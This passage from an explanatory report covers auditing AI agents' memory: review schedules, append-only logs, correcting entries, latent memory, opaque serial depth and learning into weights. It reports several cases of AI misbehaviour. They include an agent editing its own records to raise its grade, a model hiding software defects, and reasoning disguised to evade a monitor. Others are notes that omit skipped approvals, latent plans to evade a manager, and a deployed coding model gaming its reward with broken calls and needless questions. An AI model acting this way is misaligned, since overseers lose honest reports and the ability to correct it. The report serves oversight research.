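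All of these schedules fail if the reviewer stops reading and approves whatever appears. Zhang and colleagues found that their interviewees wanted more control over their memories, but warn that more control can also bring more mental effort and fatigue. False alarms add to the problem, because a manager who has dismissed twenty wrong flags may dismiss the next one without looking. If an AI reader catches 90% of the real problems and a hurried manager misses half of those, the two together catch only 45%.

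Asking the user less often helps. The interviewers suggest that a system should ask when new information contradicts a stored memory, and when it has inferred something important that the user never said. Only the user can make the decision in these cases. The wording matters too, because people tend to say yes quickly to "Save this memory?" If the system instead asks "Which toner suppliers has the office used this year?", the manager has to recall the facts, and the software can compare the answer with the entry.

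An approval rate can't show whether a manager is paying attention. A manager who approves 100 entries in a row may have a very accurate agent or may not be reading at all. The operator can find out by adding a few false entries to the review queue and counting how many the manager rejects. If the manager catches three out of ten, the estimated catch rate is 30%, though with so few tests the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The operator has to keep the test entries out of the real store, because the agent would otherwise act on the ones the manager approved.

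## Correcting memory and limiting what the agent may rewrite

An overseer who can edit an agent's memory can correct the entry behind a bad decision, confirm with a replay test that the agent's behaviour has changed, and restore an earlier version of the memory if the correction was a mistake.

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left thirteen agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with no assigned task. The program cleared each agent's context every hour, so its knowledge persisted only in text files. One agent's files contained the false belief that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. The researchers erased every mention of this, then set the agent four building and throwing tasks, five times each. It built significantly taller towers than the unedited copy. They also edited another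 agent's files, erasing a correct technique for making extra blocks. The average number of towers it built fell from six to two, and its scores on the other three tasks didn't change. The researchers chose which agents and beliefs to edit, so the results show that a precise edit is possible, but not that most edits will be this precise.

When many entries have gone wrong at once, restoring an earlier version of the whole store is quicker than correcting each one. Telling the model to ignore what it learned later is no substitute. In *ChronoMem*, Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) told three small models to answer as if nothing after a certain point had happened. The models scored between 1 and 3 out of 100 on questions about the earlier state, compared with 31 to 39 when software restored a saved copy of the memory from that point. The software also let users describe the version they wanted in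 plain words, but it picked the right one only 21% of the time on one benchmark and 33% on the other, so an auditor should choose the version by date or number.

### DeChant's four principles

DeChant proposed four principles for safe memory in 2025:

1. People can interpret the agent's memories.
2. People can add and delete memories.
3. People can isolate memories and detach them from the rest of the system.
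4. The agent cannot edit its memories.

DeChant suggests adding memories as well as deleting them, such as giving an agent a record of a bad purchase it never made, as a warning. An operator could also give every agent the same memories to make their behaviour more uniform. The third principle makes the second possible, since people can't cleanly delete a memory that is spread throughout a system, as human memories are spread across the brain. DeChant accepts that the third principle may rule out some useful kinds of memory.

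His reason for the fourth principle is that an agent graded on its own record could make the record look better instead of doing better work. Suppose the office grades the purchasing agent on how many orders arrive on time, and takes the arrival dates from the agent's notes. The agent could raise its grade by changing "arrived Thursday" to "arrived Tuesday", which takes less effort than finding a faster supplier.

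An agent can also corrupt its record without any incentive to cheat. In an experiment in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026), researchers fed an agent's log of its own actions back into its memory over three rounds of updates. The model that maintained the memory created 171 permission records based only on the agent's own log lines, compared with 4 when the added text was neutral. For the purchasing agent, "Asked the manager about order 14" might become "The manager allows orders like 14". Unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points, but the rate of legitimate actions ended 14.3 points below the control, so the main harm was that the agent did less of the work it was entitled to do.

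DeChant acknowledges a tension between letting users edit an agent's memory freely and forbidding the agent to edit it at all. A complete ban would stop an agent from correcting itself. For example, one of the island agents had recorded 50 cycles of juggling, then noticed that the cycles were too short for the block to have left its hands. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

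### An untouched log beneath a working copy

The main objection to the fourth principle is that a useful agent has to update and condense what it knows. The purchasing agent must be able to replace two days with six when Norden slows down. The experiments in *TEPA* support this objection, since an agent that never retired an entry did worse than one without memory. Keeping everything also takes more computation. In *When Does Memory Help?*, giving the model its full history used 2.7 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes).

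But an agent that overwrites entries can also lose information. *PACMI* (2026) tested a system in which a model rewrote entries in place. The system found every directly outdated entry but answered only 42% of questions about earlier values correctly, mostly because it had overwritten them. An agent's own notes can also lead to worse behavior than the records they are based on. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 hid software defects in 82% of runs when given its own notes, 1% when given raw transcripts, and 3% without memory.

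A compromise is to keep two layers. Software records every event in a log that the agent cannot change, and the agent works from an editable copy derived from it. If L is the log up to session t and f is the process that condenses it, the working copy is:

Wₜ = f(Lₜ)

If W is wrong, people can repair f and rebuild W. DeChant wrote about memories of particular events, so his fourth principle fits L well. It fits W less well, because W holds conclusions such as "Norden ships in two days", which should change when the evidence does.

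Several designs follow this pattern. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) stores the full history in fixed pages and links each summary to the pages that support it. In *Eywa* (2026), software never rewrites the evidence but can repair, replace or reject the beliefs drawn from it. *L3M* (2026) allows only one program, separate from the agent, to write to the log, and computes what the model sees from that log.

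For the purchasing agent, the permissions might look like this:

| Layer | Example | The agent may | The manager may |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Delivery notes, orders, every change to an entry | Read | Read, and remove private details if the log shows that this happened |
| Working copy | "Norden ships in two days" | Read, add and revise | Read, add, revise and delete |
| Rules | "Ask the manager before spending money" | Read | Change |

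The log resolves DeChant's concern only if the office uses it to grade the agent. If the office still takes delivery dates from the working copy, the agent can improve its grade by editing that copy.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe how to protect such a log. The program around the model writes each record, since the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Each record also contains a fingerprint, or hash, of the one before it:

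hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Each record contains a copy of the previous record's fingerprint, so if someone alters record 40, its new fingerprint no longer matches the copy in record 41. In 240 simulated runs, half of them with deliberate faults, records of everything that moved in and out of memory caught 98.3% of the faults, while a log of the agent's tool calls alone caught 16.7%. The researchers designed these faults, so real ones may be harder to catch. The design also doesn't protect against an operator who can rewrite the whole log and recompute every fingerprint. An outside auditor can guard against that by keeping a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere.

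Keeping invalidated facts in memory is useful to an auditor, but the software must withhold them from the agent. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems that keep a contradicted fact and mark it as invalid. None withheld the marked facts by default. Searches returned the old fact and ranked it above its replacement, which led agents to take unsafe actions.

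Privacy is the harder problem because the log can't stay untouched if a customer asks the office to erase their details. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that every summary and index built from a removed record then becomes suspect. The links that let an auditor trace an entry back to its source also make proper erasure possible.

### Correcting an entry

Asking the agent to forget something is not a correction. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, found that current models fail to forget information on request, even when they say they have. The auditor has to change the store:

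1. Pause the agent and freeze a copy of its memory, including the log and the search index.
2. Replace the false entry with the true statement, its source and its date.
3. Find everything that depends on the old entry, and correct, rebuild or withdraw it.
4. Start a new session and rerun the task.
5. Record the change.

The frozen copy preserves the evidence and lets the auditor undo a mistaken correction. It has to be separate from the system's own version history, because some tools discard part of that history. Su and colleagues' software, for example, deletes all later versions when it restores an earlier one. Restoring memory also doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as ordering toner.

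Replacing an entry is usually better than deleting it. If the manager deletes "Norden ships in two days", the agent may read the January delivery notes and write the same entry again. Replacing it with "Norden has taken about six days since March" gives the agent newer information to weigh against those notes. The Brightline entry also needs a replacement, such as "The office has no regular toner supplier; compare prices each time". Deletion is right when the entry contains a private detail or when nobody knows the truth.

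The third step is the easiest to skip. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed or deleted source records in six existing memory systems and checked the items derived from them. Between 70% and 94% of the affected items stayed in use, and more than 92% of later actions relied on information that was no longer valid. Their own method withdraws everything derived from the old record, rebuilds what it can and returns only the items that pass a check. On a set of tool-using tasks, it could rebuild 45% of the derived items after a correction but only 22% after a deletion, and on a second benchmark 33% and 5%. A corrected record gives the software something to rebuild from, which is another reason to prefer correction to deletion.

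The method relies on a complete record of what came from what. Ding and colleagues found that 153 of the 435 works they surveyed dealt with provenance, but mostly through plain logging that doesn't trace how one memory led to another. Without that record, the auditor has to search by subject. A search for Norden would turn up the spreadsheet that ranks it first for speed and perhaps a note reading "Use Norden for urgent orders".

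The rerun needs a new session because an old one may still hold the fact. In *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), deleting a stored record in the middle of a task had no effect at all, since the value survived in the agent's summary and plan. The auditor should then replay two groups of requests, those that the correction ought to affect and those that it ought to leave alone. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple measure of change for any update to a system:

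D = P[outcome before ≠ outcome after]

Suppose the auditor replays 30 requests and five outcomes change, so D is about 17%. If four of the changes are urgent orders that no longer go to Norden, the correction worked. The fifth, perhaps a different choice of chairs, needs an explanation.

A few clean runs are weak evidence that the agent has stopped making a mistake. If it avoids the old mistake in all of ten runs, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, because an agent with that rate would avoid the mistake in all ten about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate above 5% with the same confidence takes about 60 clean runs.

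*MemoSync* (2026), a tool for people who work with coding agents, builds some of these steps into its interface. After each run, a separate check labels each memory the agent received as violated, shaping the work, not applicable or having no visible effect. In the paper's example, the check finds that the agent broke a rule about handling payments. The user selects "Enforce this next run", which forces the rule into the agent's next turn, and the next check finds that the agent used it. This shows that the agent follows the rule when given it, but the auditor also needs a run without the forced rule to learn whether ordinary retrieval will find it.

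The record of the correction might read:

| Item | Entry in the log |
|---|---|
| Old entry | "Norden ships in two days" |
| New entry | "Norden has taken about six days since March" |
| Evidence | Delivery notes from January to June |
| Changed by | The manager, 4 December |
| Also corrected | The supplier spreadsheet |
| Test | Urgent orders went to Norden in 9 of 10 runs before and 1 of 10 after |

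### What a correction can break

Deleting a memory can make an agent worse at one task and better at another, so testing only the task that prompted the correction can be misleading. When Cloos and colleagues erased a throwing technique from one agent's files, the agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on an island's highest point. In another task, it got more objects up there than before, apparently because it went back to placing them by hand, which was slower but more reliable.

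*Forgetting Without Restarting* offers a useful standard for how much to remove when an agent has to forget a fact. The agent should end up as it would have been if it had never encountered the fact. Wiping the agent's summary and plan removed the fact, but also material the agent would have had anyway.

A gentler option is to lower a suspect entry's ranking instead of deleting it. The method that Liu and colleagues tested against planted entries multiplies each entry's similarity score by a weight w between 0 and 1. At each round, an entry that the method distrusts loses weight:

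wₜ₊₁ = wₜ × e^(−λ)

Here λ grows with suspicion and shrinks as the entry proves useful. At the settings that worked best on one set of hospital records, a fully suspect entry with no record of usefulness keeps about 1% of its weight after one round. An entry under no suspicion, also with no record of usefulness, keeps 67% after one round and 14% after five. A note about a fire extinguisher that the office replaces once a year could lose most of its weight before anyone needs it. The auditor should therefore review the entries that have lost the most weight, as they would review deletions.

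The overseer can also introduce errors. A manager who misreads a delivery note, or favors Brightline because a cousin works there, can write a false entry as easily as an attacker can. The manager's entry may do more harm, because systems that rank sources by authority, like the one Xu and colleagues tested, give more weight to what the user has confirmed than to what the agent read. The false entry then outranks correct evidence the agent has read. The log should record people's edits like the agent's, with a reason and a source. Someone other than the editor should check edits to entries about money or permissions.

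Even a good correction may not last. If Brightline's web page still contains the planted text, the agent can read it the next day and save the same sentence again. Agents also undo corrections without any new source. *KEEPER* (2026) followed an agent in a simulated home whose memory wrongly placed it in the bathroom and described an empty pot as full of something unknown. An update corrected the location but kept the claim about the pot, which stayed in memory through several more observations of the empty pot. Later the location became wrong again, although the agent had never left the kitchen.

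To prevent this, the software can keep the rejected claim in a place the agent doesn't search, and hold any new entry that matches it until a person reviews it. *MoM* (2026) describes a memory that works partly in this way. It stores one current value for each fact, keeps every replaced value with its source, and can mark a value as wrong or leave a conflict open until better evidence arrives. *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) points out that several agents may have copied one outdated note, so repetition shouldn't count as better evidence. The auditor should also block or report the page itself, and search the write log for the subject after a day and again after a week.

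### When reviewers influence what the agent writes

An agent's notes are useful to an auditor because the agent writes them for its own later use. They could become less useful if developers train agents on how their notes look to reviewers, or if operators keep the agents whose notes raise the fewest alarms.

Suppose training gives the purchasing agent 1 point for a fast order and 0.8 for an order that waits for approval, and deducts 0.5 for any note that admits to skipping approval. The agent then earns 0.5 for skipping approval and admitting it, 0.8 for waiting, and 1 for skipping approval without leaving a note, even though the developer wanted it to wait.

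No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested this on memory notes. The closest evidence concerns the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) describes training models with a score that rewarded correct answers and penalised particular strings in the reasoning. The models learned to disguise the same information. A reviewer who saw the forbidden strings disappear would have wrongly concluded that the reasoning had changed.

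Other researchers have found ways to limit the damage. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) starts from mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Applied to notes and actions, it is:

I(notes; actions) = H(actions) − H(actions | notes)

H is uncertainty, measured in bits. If the agent skips approval on half its orders and records every skip, its notes remove all the uncertainty and I is 1 bit. If it records none, I is 0. Rewarding models for reasoning that was informative about their outputs kept the reasoning from becoming obscure, even when the models were also trained against a monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that a related method made uninformative reasoning informative again without feedback from a monitor. It is still unclear whether the improvement survives further training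 under pressure.

Applying these findings to memory is an inference. Notes differ from reasoning because a later session has to understand them, which gives the agent a reason to keep them informative. But a later session of the same model might understand a hint that a person would miss, and leaving out a skipped approval doesn't hurt the agent's work if no later task depends on it. Pressure to leave things out could also arise without training. If the manager deletes every note about skipped approvals and the agent can see those deletions, it may conclude that it shouldn't write such notes, when the manager objected to skipping approvals.

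Developers can reduce the pressure by grading agents on their logged actions and keeping reviewers' opinions of the notes out of training. Auditors can also check for the effect by comparing the notes with the log. Suppose the log records ten skipped approvals in the month before reviews began and ten in the month after, and the agent's notes mention eight of the first ten but only one of the second. The agent is then skipping approvals as often as before but reporting them less honestly.

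## Auditing memory kept as vectors or hidden model state

An auditor can compare an agent's notes with its log only if the notes are readable. Many agents also store lists of numbers, and researchers are developing memories that contain only numbers. How much an auditor loses depends on whether the numbers help the software find readable text or replace that text.

### How a sentence becomes a vector

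An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The simplest method splits the text into tokens, looks up the numbers the model learned for each token in training, and averages them. Most systems first pass the text through a neural network and produce hundreds or thousands of numbers for each text.

Suppose instead that a vector had only three numbers, which measured how far a text concerns speed, supplies and permission. The request "Order toner for tomorrow" might become (1, 2, 0). The software compares it with each entry by cosine similarity:

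sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and |a| is the vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the Brightline entry, this gives (1×1 + 2×3 + 0×0) / (√5 × √10) ≈ 0.99.

| Entry | Vector | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| "This office always buys toner from Brightline" | (1, 3, 0) | 0.99 |
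| "Norden ships in two days" | (3, 1, 0) | 0.71 |
| "Always ask the manager first" | (0, 1, 3) | 0.28 |

If the software gives the agent only the two closest entries, the agent won't see the instruction to ask the manager, because that instruction applies to every order but resembles few of them.

In a real vector the numbers have no labels, so an auditor can recompute the 0.99 but can't trace it to "supplies". Simple averaging also ignores word order, so "Ask before you order" and "Order before you ask" would get the same vector.

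### A readable store with an unreadable index

If the system keeps each sentence beside its vector, all the earlier checks still work. The auditor can also recompute each vector from its sentence and compare it with the stored one. A mismatch means the index is out of date or someone has altered it, and the system may retrieve the entry for the wrong requests.

The auditor can also run a fixed set of typical requests and list the entries that never reach the model. If "Always ask the manager first" is on that list, the rule is correct and readable but has no effect. The office should move it to an instruction file that the program loads in every session.

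A store with no text is a different problem. A developer might delete the sentences to save space and keep only the vectors, or the agent might save hidden state that never was a sentence. Four questions show how much an auditor can do with any store:

1. Does the system store memories in words?
2. Can a person explain why the software retrieved a particular memory?
3. Can people detach memories from the model?
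4. Does the agent reason in words about what it retrieved?

| Question | Plain text file | Vector database that keeps the text | Latent memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored in words? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Retrieval explainable? | Mostly, since the program loads the file or the agent opens it by name | Partly, since the scores are available but the reasons for them aren't | Partly, and the auditor can't read what the software retrieved |
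| Detachable? | Yes, line by line | Yes, if people delete both the text and its vector | In some designs |
| Reasons in words? | Often | Often | It doesn't have to |

A latent memory is one that the model reads as numbers instead of words. Some latent memories can meet DeChant's third principle for safe memory, that memories be easy to detach, while failing the first, that people can interpret them. It is hardest to tell from a system's design whether a memory influenced the model's behavior, because a model can act even on a text entry without mentioning it.

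### How a latent memory works

Dorovatas, Kalaj and Aljundi (2026), in *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories*, describe a method called Experiential Latent Memory, or ELM. It stores what a model gains from working on a problem as a soft prompt, a short run of vectors placed in front of the model's input as if they were extra words. The method makes one memory for each problem:

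1. The model answers the question, and the software creates 20 vectors that start out as the embeddings of the question's own text.
2. With those vectors in front of the question, the model tries the question eight times.
3. The most common answer counts as correct. Attempts that reach it score 1, and the others score 0.
4. The software adjusts the 20 vectors to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model's weights don't change.
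5. After ten rounds of attempts and adjustments, the software files the vectors in the store.

Each memory also needs a key, which the search compares with new questions. The simplest key is the average of the memory's 20 vectors, p₁ to p₂₀:

k = mean(p₁, …, p₂₀)

The software averages the token vectors of a new question in the same way to get q, then retrieves the memory whose key has the highest sim(q, k). A second version compares the model's internal activations at every layer and averages the scores. In both versions, the model answers once with the retrieved memory and once without it. If the answers differ, a separate verifier model picks one.

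The table shows the percentage of competition mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, solved with different kinds of memory. The ELM scores are for the simpler key.

| Memory | MATH500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 20.0 | 3.3 |
| Past solutions, as text | 46.3 | 21.7 | 3.3 |
| Condensed lessons, as text | 42.7 | 24.2 | 3.3 |
| Saved hidden state (a method called LAG) | 44.0 | 19.2 | 4.4 |
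| ELM | 51.4 | 26.0 | 6.7 |

The gain on MATH500, which has 500 problems, is the most convincing. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 3.3% to 6.7% means one more problem solved. With a second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ELM raised the MATH500 score from 67% to about 72.5%, but LAG did better on AIME24, scoring 16.7% to ELM's 13%.

Each memory takes up only about 80,000 numbers, or 0.001% of the model's size, but making one takes 80 attempts at a single problem, in ten rounds of eight. Dorovatas and colleagues argue that text memories do worse because they keep only what a model wrote and leave out what it computed, such as its uncertainty and the approaches it abandoned. If text memories also do worse with larger models and on ordinary work, developers will have a commercial reason to give up readable memory.

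On AMC23, the researchers counted the answers that each model's five best memories changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. About a fifth of the changes were from right to wrong. Simple statistics did not predict which memories would be useful, and the researchers did only a limited analysis of what individual memories encode.

A purchasing agent with this kind of memory might store the lesson about approval as 20 vectors that make it slightly more likely to order immediately, so the auditor would have no suspicious sentence to find.

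### Why latent memory weakens monitoring of written reasoning

Overseers often read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. This works partly because current models process input through a stack of layers, and the output of the last layers can return to the first layers only as text. A long chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through text.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this into a measurement. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of calculations, each depending on the one before, that a system can carry out without passing through readable text. A step combines two numbers, and steps that run side by side count once. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because the system can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. For a model with L layers and vectors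 of D numbers that processes T tokens, the depth grows in proportion to:

L × (log T + log D)

For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the researchers calculate an upper bound on depth of 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T steps, where T is the length of the text. That comes to 11,662 at the model's maximum text length, and doubling the length adds only 20 steps to the bound. Depth matters because complexity theorists believe that some problems, including some kinds of planning, can't be solved in a few steps however much work runs in parallel.

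A memory in text adds no depth, since each session starts again from something people can read. If the memory holds activations, one session can read the store, compute further and write the result back for the next session to continue. With d steps in each session, the chain after n sessions can reach about:

n × d

For a model as deep as Gemma 3 27B, 100 linked sessions would allow a chain of more than a million steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the model's size and text length no longer limit the chain's length. Counting every use of the model would give a limit, but probably one too high to be reassuring.

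If the purchasing agent spent several weeks working out how to place orders without the manager noticing, and its memory were text, the plan would probably leave traces in its reasoning or notes. An agent with latent memory could instead do part of the planning in each session and store the result as vectors, while its written reasoning might mention only ordinary purchases such as toner.

This argument is about what a design permits. Neither paper on opaque depth reports an agent that did it. Opaque depth wouldn't build up this way in ELM as published, because the software trains each new memory on its own question and doesn't feed earlier memories into it. A low opaque depth also doesn't guarantee honest reasoning. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) count a model's written reasoning as readable even if training has made it garbled,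 so that developers can calculate the measure before training a model.

Sheffield and colleagues consider a chain of latent memories less worrying than a model that reasons in vectors at every step, because the memory loop runs more slowly. They discuss a looser definition that would ignore loops with only one step a day or a week, but their main definition still includes latent memory. They also call it scary to train a model to store and fetch information in ways people can't understand. The slower pace wouldn't be very reassuring for an agent that starts a new session every few minutes.

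Shared latent memory also makes it harder for one copy of a model to monitor another. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* explains that if the monitor can read the shared memory, the agent could use it to pass the monitor signals that no person can see, but without that access the monitor knows less than the agent it is watching.

### Conversation history that developers can't read

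Some AI providers already return part of an agent's history in a form that developers can't read. When a conversation grows too long for the context window, the provider can replace its older part with something shorter, which is called compaction. If a program saves the result and uses it in a later session, the result is agent memory.

When OpenAI compacts a conversation, it returns an encrypted item that carries forward "key prior state and reasoning". OpenAI describes this item as opaque and "not intended to be human-interpretable". OpenAI's sample response shows the user's message in plain text next to the encrypted item. According to an earlier version of OpenAI's guide, quoted by a user in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, user messages stay word for word, while one encrypted item replaces the assistant's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning.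 OpenAI has deprecated the option for developers to write their own compaction instructions.

xAI also returns encrypted content and tells developers not to parse or modify it. They can keep it in their own database, but it has meaning only when they send it back to xAI.

Anthropic's approach is more open. *Compaction*, a guide to a test version from January 2026, describes a block containing a summary that Claude writes, and gives the default prompt for it, which developers can replace. *Compaction overview*, which covers a newer version, also describes a written summary and a replaceable prompt, but doesn't specify whether the returned block is plain text.

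Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company sends Claude's reasoning back to developers in encrypted blocks so that competitors can't use it to train their own models. Someone who inspects a transcript can't read those blocks, so a transcript that looks complete may lack the reasoning behind each action.

The provider can read encrypted text, and an outside auditor can ask for access to it, but nobody, including the provider, can simply read a latent memory. OpenAI calls its compaction item a "summary" in one place, while the older guide says it preserves the model's "latent understanding", so it is unclear whether the item contains text. An auditor should ask the provider whether it does, and ask the operator to save each conversation before compaction replaces it.

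### What can replace reading the store

No substitute recovers everything that an auditor would learn from a readable entry.

| Substitute | What it recovers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding the numbers into text | An approximate description of the content | Whatever the decoder leaves out or invents |
| Questioning the agent | Whether the memory contains a particular fact | Anything the auditor doesn't think to ask |
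| Deleting a memory and replaying requests | The memory's effect on those requests | Its content, and its effect on other requests |
| Keeping a text copy | The material that went into the memory | What the model learned from that material |
| Steering the memory with written instructions | What the memory was supposed to learn | Whether it learned that and nothing else |

Vectors that came from ordinary sentences are the easiest to decode. An auditor who has the agent's embedding model and a log can convert every delivery note, web page and message in the log into vectors, then look for matches in the store. The same text gives the same vector apart from rounding, so any stored vector without a match needs investigation. The auditor can also search the store for vectors close to that of a worrying sentence, such as "Orders go faster without approval".

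Hidden state that was never text needs a tool to translate it, such as a natural language autoencoder. Researchers train a copy of the model to describe the original's internal state in words, and judge the description by how well the state can be rebuilt from it. Sheffield and colleagues warn that rewarding this reconstruction may turn the words into an arbitrary code that only the tool can use. They doubt that such tools can fully replace readable reasoning, and expect them to work less well as models grow. An auditor can still test a tool by giving it memories made from known text and comparing its output with that text. Like activation probes, these tools need access to the model's internal state.

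**Questioning** the model works best with facts it couldn't have learned beforehand. Bennett, Zollo and Zemel (2026), in *Tell Me What To Learn*, tested an unreadable memory by giving it documents with false facts, such as "Angola is in Antarctica". After each update, they asked about that fact and about related ones that should not have changed, such as Kenya's location. If the answer about Kenya changed too, the update had altered more than it should. They also repeated questions about earlier documents to check what the memory had kept.

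The auditor could ask the purchasing agent how long Norden takes to deliver, then ask about a supplier that none of the documents mention. As in the completeness test, the agent should answer both questions with and without its memory.

**Deletion and replay** work on latent memories as they do on text if the system stores each memory separately. ELM already runs part of this test, because it answers every question with and without the retrieved memory. An operator who saved both answers could keep a running list of the memories that change what the agent does. An auditor could then read the requests where each memory changed the answer to get an idea of when it takes effect, even without knowing what it contains.

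**A text copy** is easy to keep. For each ELM memory, the software could save the question, the attempts and the winning answer. LAG already does part of this, since it finds saved hidden state by its accompanying text. But the copy shows only where the memory came from. To find out whether it also explains the agent's behaviour, the auditor can replace the latent memory with the text copy and replay the same requests. In the mathematics tests, past solutions in text helped Llama much less than latent memories made from its attempts, so this swap may often change the agent's behaviour. The copy is still useful if a memory has to be removed, because the operator can delete the bad source and rebuild the memory from the rest.

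**Written instructions** give the auditor something to read about what the agent should remember. In the method that Bennett and colleagues developed, each document arrives with a plain-language instruction that controls what the memory keeps from it. If M is the memory, I the instruction, D the document and U the update process, then:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, Iₜ, Dₜ)

The researchers give the example of a medical practice whose agent learns from old phone calls between nurses and patients. Doctors could tell it to learn when nurses called in a doctor, but to ignore the outdated drug doses in the same calls. In the experiments, the method followed instructions on topics that weren't in its training data. It was also better at ignoring unwanted material than systems that add text to the model's prompt.

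An instruction shows only what someone asked for. In the formula, each new memory also depends on the previous one, so unreadable computation can continue from one update to the next. People can save the whole memory before an update and restore it afterwards, but removing one document's contribution is harder than deleting one ELM memory.

The office could instruct its agent, "Learn from these orders how long each supplier takes. Learn nothing about approvals." After the update, the auditor would test whether the agent gives the right delivery times and whether it asks for approval on urgent orders as often as before.

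## Auditing what an agent has learned into its weights

An operator can remove a latent memory from its store even if nobody can read it. But an agent that learns by changing its weights has no separate store, because the weights that hold a new lesson also hold everything else the model knows.

### How experience enters the weights

Each weight controls how strongly one unit of a neural network influences another. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, training adjusts these numbers gradually until the network responds usefully. Developers can add an agent's experience by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on new examples, such as a year of the office's orders. They can also leave the original weights alone and train an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that the program adds to them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapter changes it to:

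W′ = W + B × A

B is a tall, narrow table, and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the adapter adds 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many. Developers can also repeat either kind of training while people use the agent, and use their reactions to guide the changes.

None of these methods stores a fact in one place. Suppose a toy model has two weights, a and b, and estimates delivery times as a + b for Norden and a for Brightline. Each training update makes the smallest change to the weights that fits the new fact.

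| Step | Weights (a, b) | Days for Norden | Days for Brightline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lesson | (3, 3) | 6 | 3 |
| The model learns that Norden takes two days | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| The model then learns that Brightline takes four | (4, 1) | 5 | 4 |
| The auditor subtracts the Norden update | (6, 3) | 9 | 6 |
| The same model without the Norden lesson | (4, 3) | 7 | 4 |

The weight *a* affects the estimates for both suppliers, so neither weight is an entry for Norden alone. The lesson about Brightline therefore changed the Norden estimate from two days to five, although it didn't mention Norden.

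The last two rows show why an auditor can't undo one lesson by subtracting its update. Without the Norden update, the result still differs from a model that never had the lesson, because the size of the Brightline update depended on the weights the model already had. A real model has billions of weights, so one lesson usually disturbs the others far less, but the lessons still share weights.

### The same fact in a file and in an adapter

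Suppose one purchasing agent has "Norden ships in two days" in a text file and another has learned it through an adapter. The auditor's work would compare as follows:

| Task | Text file | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Find the belief | Search for "Norden" | Ask how long Norden takes, in several wordings, with and without the adapter |
| Date it | Read the write log | Test saved copies of the adapter from different dates |
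| Trace it | Follow the log to the delivery notes | Narrow it down to the batch of examples that the training used between two copies |
| Correct it | Replace the sentence | Train on the new delivery time, or return to an older copy and retrain without the bad examples |
| Confirm the correction | Read the file, then replay urgent orders | Replay urgent orders, and many unrelated requests that the training may have affected |

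If the operator kept saved copies, an auditor can find when the agent acquired the belief by testing the middle copy, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. This takes about ten rounds for 1,000 copies. If the belief came and went, as Norden's estimate did in the toy model, the search may end at the wrong date.

The result is also less precise than a log entry, because it gives the auditor a batch of perhaps thousands of examples, several of which may have contributed. Han and colleagues note that memory in weights is harder to localise, and that changing it may require another edit or retraining. They also ask whether a system can correct a harmful memory without side effects, which the toy model could not do.

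An auditor has to ask about a belief to find it in the agent's weights. The manager would think to ask about Norden, but probably wouldn't ask whether the agent had learned that orders under 50 euros never need approval. If the agent had stored that rule in a text file, the auditor could have found it by reading the file, without suspecting anything.

### Agents that already learn from use

Most products with a memory feature leave the weights unchanged, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out of ChatGPT.

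The clearest public example of a deployed agent whose weights change is Composer, a coding model from the company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor updates it with reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by reward. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs a set of tests and releases the new version if it finds no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours, so the model may change during a user's workday.

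In a comparison with users of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But Composer also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor had discarded examples with incorrect tool calls, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

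Composer learns one set of weights from many people, so its habits reflect its users collectively rather than any one person. Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions for particular organisations, which would be closer to the purchasing agent's case.

Other companies train on user feedback without updating the model continuously. Cognition, which also makes coding agents, says it changes its training runs in response to feedback from real users. For example, its developers found that the agent lacked tools for tracing code, so they built those tools and retrained the model.

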